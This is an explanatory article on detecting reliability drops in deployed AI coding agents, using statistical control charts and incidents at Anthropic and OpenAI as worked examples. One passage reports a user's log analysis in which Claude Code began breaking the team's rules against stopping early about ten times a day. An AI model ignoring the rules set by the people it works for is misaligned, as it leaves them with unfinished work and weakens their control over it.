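| Claude: most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | none given |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | slightly worse in internal tests |
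| Claude Code: earlier reasoning lost | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code: instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 3% on one evaluation |
| Codex: language switches mid-sentence | not given | after 31 October 2025 | under 0.25% of sessions |

In all three investigations complaints from users came first, and the firm's own monitoring initially showed no matching problem.

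### A fault in 0.8% of requests

The first Claude fault sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests usually went back to the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

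Suppose the same fault hit 0.8% of the customer-service agent's sessions and made every one of them fail. Since nine in ten of those sessions would otherwise have succeeded, the failure rate would rise from 10% to 10.72%. With 200 graded sessions a day, the cumulative sum chart designed to detect a rise to 12% would take about 52 days on average to raise an alarm. The real fault had been running for 24 days when the load-balancing change made it worse. Many affected sessions would probably have succeeded anyway, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic gives this as one reason its evaluations missed the problem. If the fault made only a third of the affected sessions fail, the average wait would be about 170 days, half the chart's normal interval between false alarms.

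The share of requests affected may also understate the share of sessions affected. If a session makes 20 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the fault affects about 15% of sessions. If follow-up requests return to the same server, the fault affects fewer sessions but harms each one more.

A provider can detect misrouting much more easily if it records which server handled each session. If misrouted sessions fail 40% of the time, grading 13 of them gives an 80% chance of detecting the problem in a single test at the 5% level. Grading 200 random sessions a day would take about eight days to collect 13 misrouted ones, while grading some sessions from every group of servers would take one day. Even with ten groups to test, about 22 sessions from each would be enough.

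Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Its privacy controls had also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. It promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on production systems.

### Rare but obvious errors

The second Claude fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. One affected model, Opus 4.1, was degraded for 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic status notice quoted by Willison, a software developer. A similar fault made Codex switch languages mid-sentence.

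Neither fault would change an overall failure rate much. The Codex fault affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so it could raise the rate by at most 0.25 percentage points. But a healthy agent almost never produces text in an unexpected script, so a program that checks for such text needs very little data to detect a fault. At a rate of 0.25%, there is a 92% chance of at least one case in 1,000 sessions, which is five days of grading for the example agent. Anthropic has since added such a test to its deployment process.

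The third Claude fault was much harder to find. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. The chips were doing some calculations at higher numerical precision than others, so different steps ranked different tokens as most probable. In August 2025, the engineers fixed the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

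After extensive investigation, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but it rolled the change back there too. That was sensible, because undoing a suspect change can take much less work than proving that it caused the damage.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort in March 2026, after internal tests showed that the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic restored the higher setting after 34 days. Better statistics would not have helped much, since the company already knew about the loss in quality and had misjudged how much users would mind.

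The second change was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so at every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

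A benchmark that runs every task without a pause would never trigger this bug. An overall chart would detect it slowly, since most sessions are unaffected. Suppose 5% of the example agent's sessions resume after a long pause, and their failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall failure rate then rises by half a percentage point. A single test at the 5% significance level needs about 22,600 sessions, or 113 days, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Testing the resumed sessions separately takes about 70 of them, or one week of grading.

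The third change told the model to keep its messages short. It passed several weeks of testing, but engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and found that the instruction lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic reverted it after four days. If a similar instruction raised the example agent's failure rate from 10% to 13%, the cumulative sum would take about five days to detect the increase.

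Some users found evidence in their own logs. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes how Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, analysed 234,760 tool calls. The number of files the agent read before each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and it began to break the team's rules against stopping early about ten times a day after 8 March, four days after the effort setting changed. These measures need no grader, but the team's tasks may also have changed, and reading fewer files isn't necessarily a failure.

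Logs can also become misleading when the software that writes them changes. Replying to a detailed user analysis, bcherny, an engineer on the Claude Code team, explained that one update had hidden the model's reasoning from the display without changing the reasoning. Anyone who used the display to measure how much the agent reasoned would have seen a sharp drop.

### Codex and the limits of a thorough search

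OpenAI's engineers spent a week testing hypotheses. They reran evaluations on every version of the Codex client since 0.40, on each type of hardware, and with the prompts from the previous two months. They also built models to predict hourly user retention from features such as client version, time of day and server cluster. Some older hardware did slightly worse in both analyses, so they removed it.

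Another contributor was compaction, in which the agent summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Accuracy fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. Users were also connecting more external tools. Tibo concludes that the complaints came from several small faults and changes in how people used the product, not from a single large fault.

The search missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch dates it to a release of 1 October 2025. Fitch reported its cause to OpenAI 99 days later, on 8 January 2026. Commands that Codex ran could receive different environment settings from those in the user's terminal, and some then fell back to slower or different behaviour without an error message. According to Fitch, this happened only in release builds and with certain setups. OpenAI's tests had included the affected versions,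 so they probably lacked the setups that triggered the fault. This is Fitch's own account, and it doesn't establish how many users were affected.

The most useful change may have been the improved feedback command, which let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware that had handled the conversation. Anthropic had been unable to do this in August. With this information, an operator can compare complaint rates between servers or versions on the same day, so that a wave of bad publicity affects both rates.

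### Public trackers

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem also prompted outsiders to build their own monitors. One of them, Marginlab, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must reach about 13.8 points to count as significant over one day (50 runs), 4.8 points over a week (350 runs), and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 runs). Even four weeks of data is therefore not enough to reliably detect a two-point loss.

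In late January 2026 the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4 points over a month. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, an Anthropic engineer said that a fault had entered Claude Code's harness on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on the 28th. Three bad days can lower a 30-day average by 4 points only if the pass rate on those days falls by 40 points. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) records a separate incident on 25 January, for which engineers deployed a fix within two hours. Most of the drop probably had a cause other than these two incidents or was chance.

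One commenter objected that the tracker seemed to allow for noise in only one of the two periods it compared. If both periods are equally long, this raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 17%. A second error may cancel this one, because the limits treat tasks as independent draws, but reruns of the same 50 tasks vary less than independent draws would. If the variance is half as large, as it was for one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, the risk returns to about 5%, which is still too high for a daily test.

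A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Even five times a day would produce more runs in one day than the tracker collects in four weeks. According to qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker always uses the newest client and model. The results therefore reflect what subscribers get, but a better model can hide a fault in the client.

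*Did They Nerf Claude?* asks 50 expert-level science questions twice a day. It has removed 21 runs that hit the subscription's usage cap or had partial server failures. Removing the capped runs is reasonable, but the server failures should stay in the record. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots pass rates like share prices, with each bar running from the previous day's result to the current day's. If each day has 50 independent tasks and the agent passes about half, the day-to-day difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the bars mostly show noise.

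AI Productivity describes another site that collects users' impressions instead of test results. Such impressions did reveal the real faults of 2025 and 2026, but users also report faults that don't exist. A developer in the Hacker News discussion recalled announcing improvements that had not yet gone live and then seeing users praise the restored performance.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

After an alarm, the grader is the easiest thing to check. The operator regrades archived sessions with the current grader and compares the new grades with the old ones. The archive should contain confirmed failures as well as successes, because a grader that has started to miss failures will still grade the successes correctly.

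The next check is to rerun a fixed set of tasks with both the current agent and the version from the baseline period. The runs should alternate on the same day with the same time and memory limits, since Anthropic found that resources alone can change what an evaluation measures. If only the current version has become worse, the release caused the decline. If the old version also does worse than it used to, the cause is probably outside the operator's code, in the hosted model, a tool or a server.

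A small rerun can't rule out a small drop in reliability. If half of the variance comes from fixed differences between tasks, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 12% takes about 1,500 runs of each version. A hundred runs of each can detect only a rise of about eight percentage points or more. The Codex investigation also shows that a finding of no drop applies only to the setups tested.

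Splitting live sessions by task type, version, customer and server can locate a fault that the fixed tasks don't reveal. With many groups, some will look worse by chance, so the operator should retest the suspicious group on sessions graded after the alarm. The sessions that set off the alarm shouldn't be reused, because if the alarm was false, their results were worse by chance.

The operator can then compare the estimated start of the decline with the change log. A match can easily be a coincidence. If a team makes two releases a week at random times, there is an 86% chance that at least one falls within three days of any given date. The evidence that a release caused the decline is much stronger if the failure rate recovers after the team undoes it. Change logs can also be incomplete. Thariq, another Claude Code engineer, apologised for not listing a change to how the agent asks users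 questions.

| Result | Likely cause | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Archived sessions get different grades | The grader changed | Restore the old grader, or regrade the baseline sessions |
| Only the current version does worse on fixed tasks | A release | Keep it and repair the agent |
| Both versions do worse than before | Hosted model, tool or server | Keep it while seeking a repair or replacement |
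| Fixed tasks unchanged, one live group worse | A fault the fixed tasks miss, or harder requests in that group | Keep it until the cause is known |
| Every group unchanged, but the mix has shifted | Different customer requests | Reweight it or estimate a new one |
| No difference anywhere | Chance, or a loss too small for these checks | Keep it and grade more sessions |

### When to replace the baseline

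An operator should estimate a new baseline after deciding to accept a change as normal, such as a different grader, a lasting change in customers' requests or a model whose reliability is good enough. An unexplained alarm is a bad reason to estimate a new baseline, because the baseline would then include the effect of whatever caused the alarm. After a repair, the old baseline is still useful for checking that the agent has fully recovered.

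When releases are frequent, it is impossible to collect a new baseline for every version. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days, and a single baseline takes far longer than that. It is more practical to keep one accepted failure rate across many versions and mark each release on the chart.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends a baseline of two to four weeks, followed by rolling updates, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones, on the grounds that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look abnormal. But the guidance is also meant to catch a slowly rising escalation rate, which requires a fixed reference as well as a rolling one.

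Such a short baseline also makes the example agent's cumulative sum prone to false alarms. If the baseline estimate is one standard error too low, false alarms occur about every 110 days with four weeks of baseline data and about every 73 days with two weeks.

### How far to trust the guidance

AWS recommends control charts, change-point detection and trend analysis, with a baseline that covers busy periods, quiet periods and seasonal variation. These methods are suitable, but AWS doesn't specify control limits, an acceptable false-alarm rate or how many sessions to grade. Both AWS pages rate the risk of ignoring their advice as high without giving data, and both point readers to Amazon's own monitoring products. The pages are reasonable checklists, but they don't show that the methods work on agents.

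The newer page is more specific about how to respond to alarms. It recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for security problems, because teams that treat every alarm as equally urgent start to ignore them. It also recommends showing releases and anomalies on the same dashboard, which would have helped Anthropic in August 2025.

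Surveys of how many organisations monitor their agents would be weak evidence of how many use these methods. A firm that records only crashes and response times could truthfully say it monitors its agents, but those records would not have revealed most of the faults above. Asking firms how many sessions they grade and how often their alarms are false would be more useful.

### The price of a false alarm and of a late one

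False alarms use up skilled people's time. OpenAI took some of its best engineers off other work for its investigation, and they reviewed more than 100 code changes and removed over 60 feature flags. When alarms come late, companies lose money and trust. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints nine days before Anthropic explained them. Laurenzo's team switched to another supplier, and Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. Fortune (2026) expected even the explanation to feed speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power.

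An operator can weigh the two costs when setting the alarm threshold. Suppose each false alarm costs $F$, a real loss costs $L$ for every day it goes unnoticed, and $k$ such losses occur each year. On the example agent's cumulative sum, doubling the interval $B$ between false alarms adds 1.7 days to the detection delay, so the yearly cost is roughly

$$\frac{365F}{B} + kL\left(9.5+1.7\log_2\frac{B}{350}\right).$$

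Setting the derivative with respect to $B$ to zero gives

$$B^* = \frac{365\,F\ln 2}{1.7\,kL} \approx \frac{149\,F}{kL}.$$

If the agent handles 5,000 sessions a day, a two-percentage-point drop in reliability causes 100 extra failures a day, which cost $1,000 at $10 each. If there are two such drops a year and each false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate, the best average interval between false alarms is about 370 days, close to the 350 used so far. If each failure costs $100 instead, the best interval falls to about five weeks.
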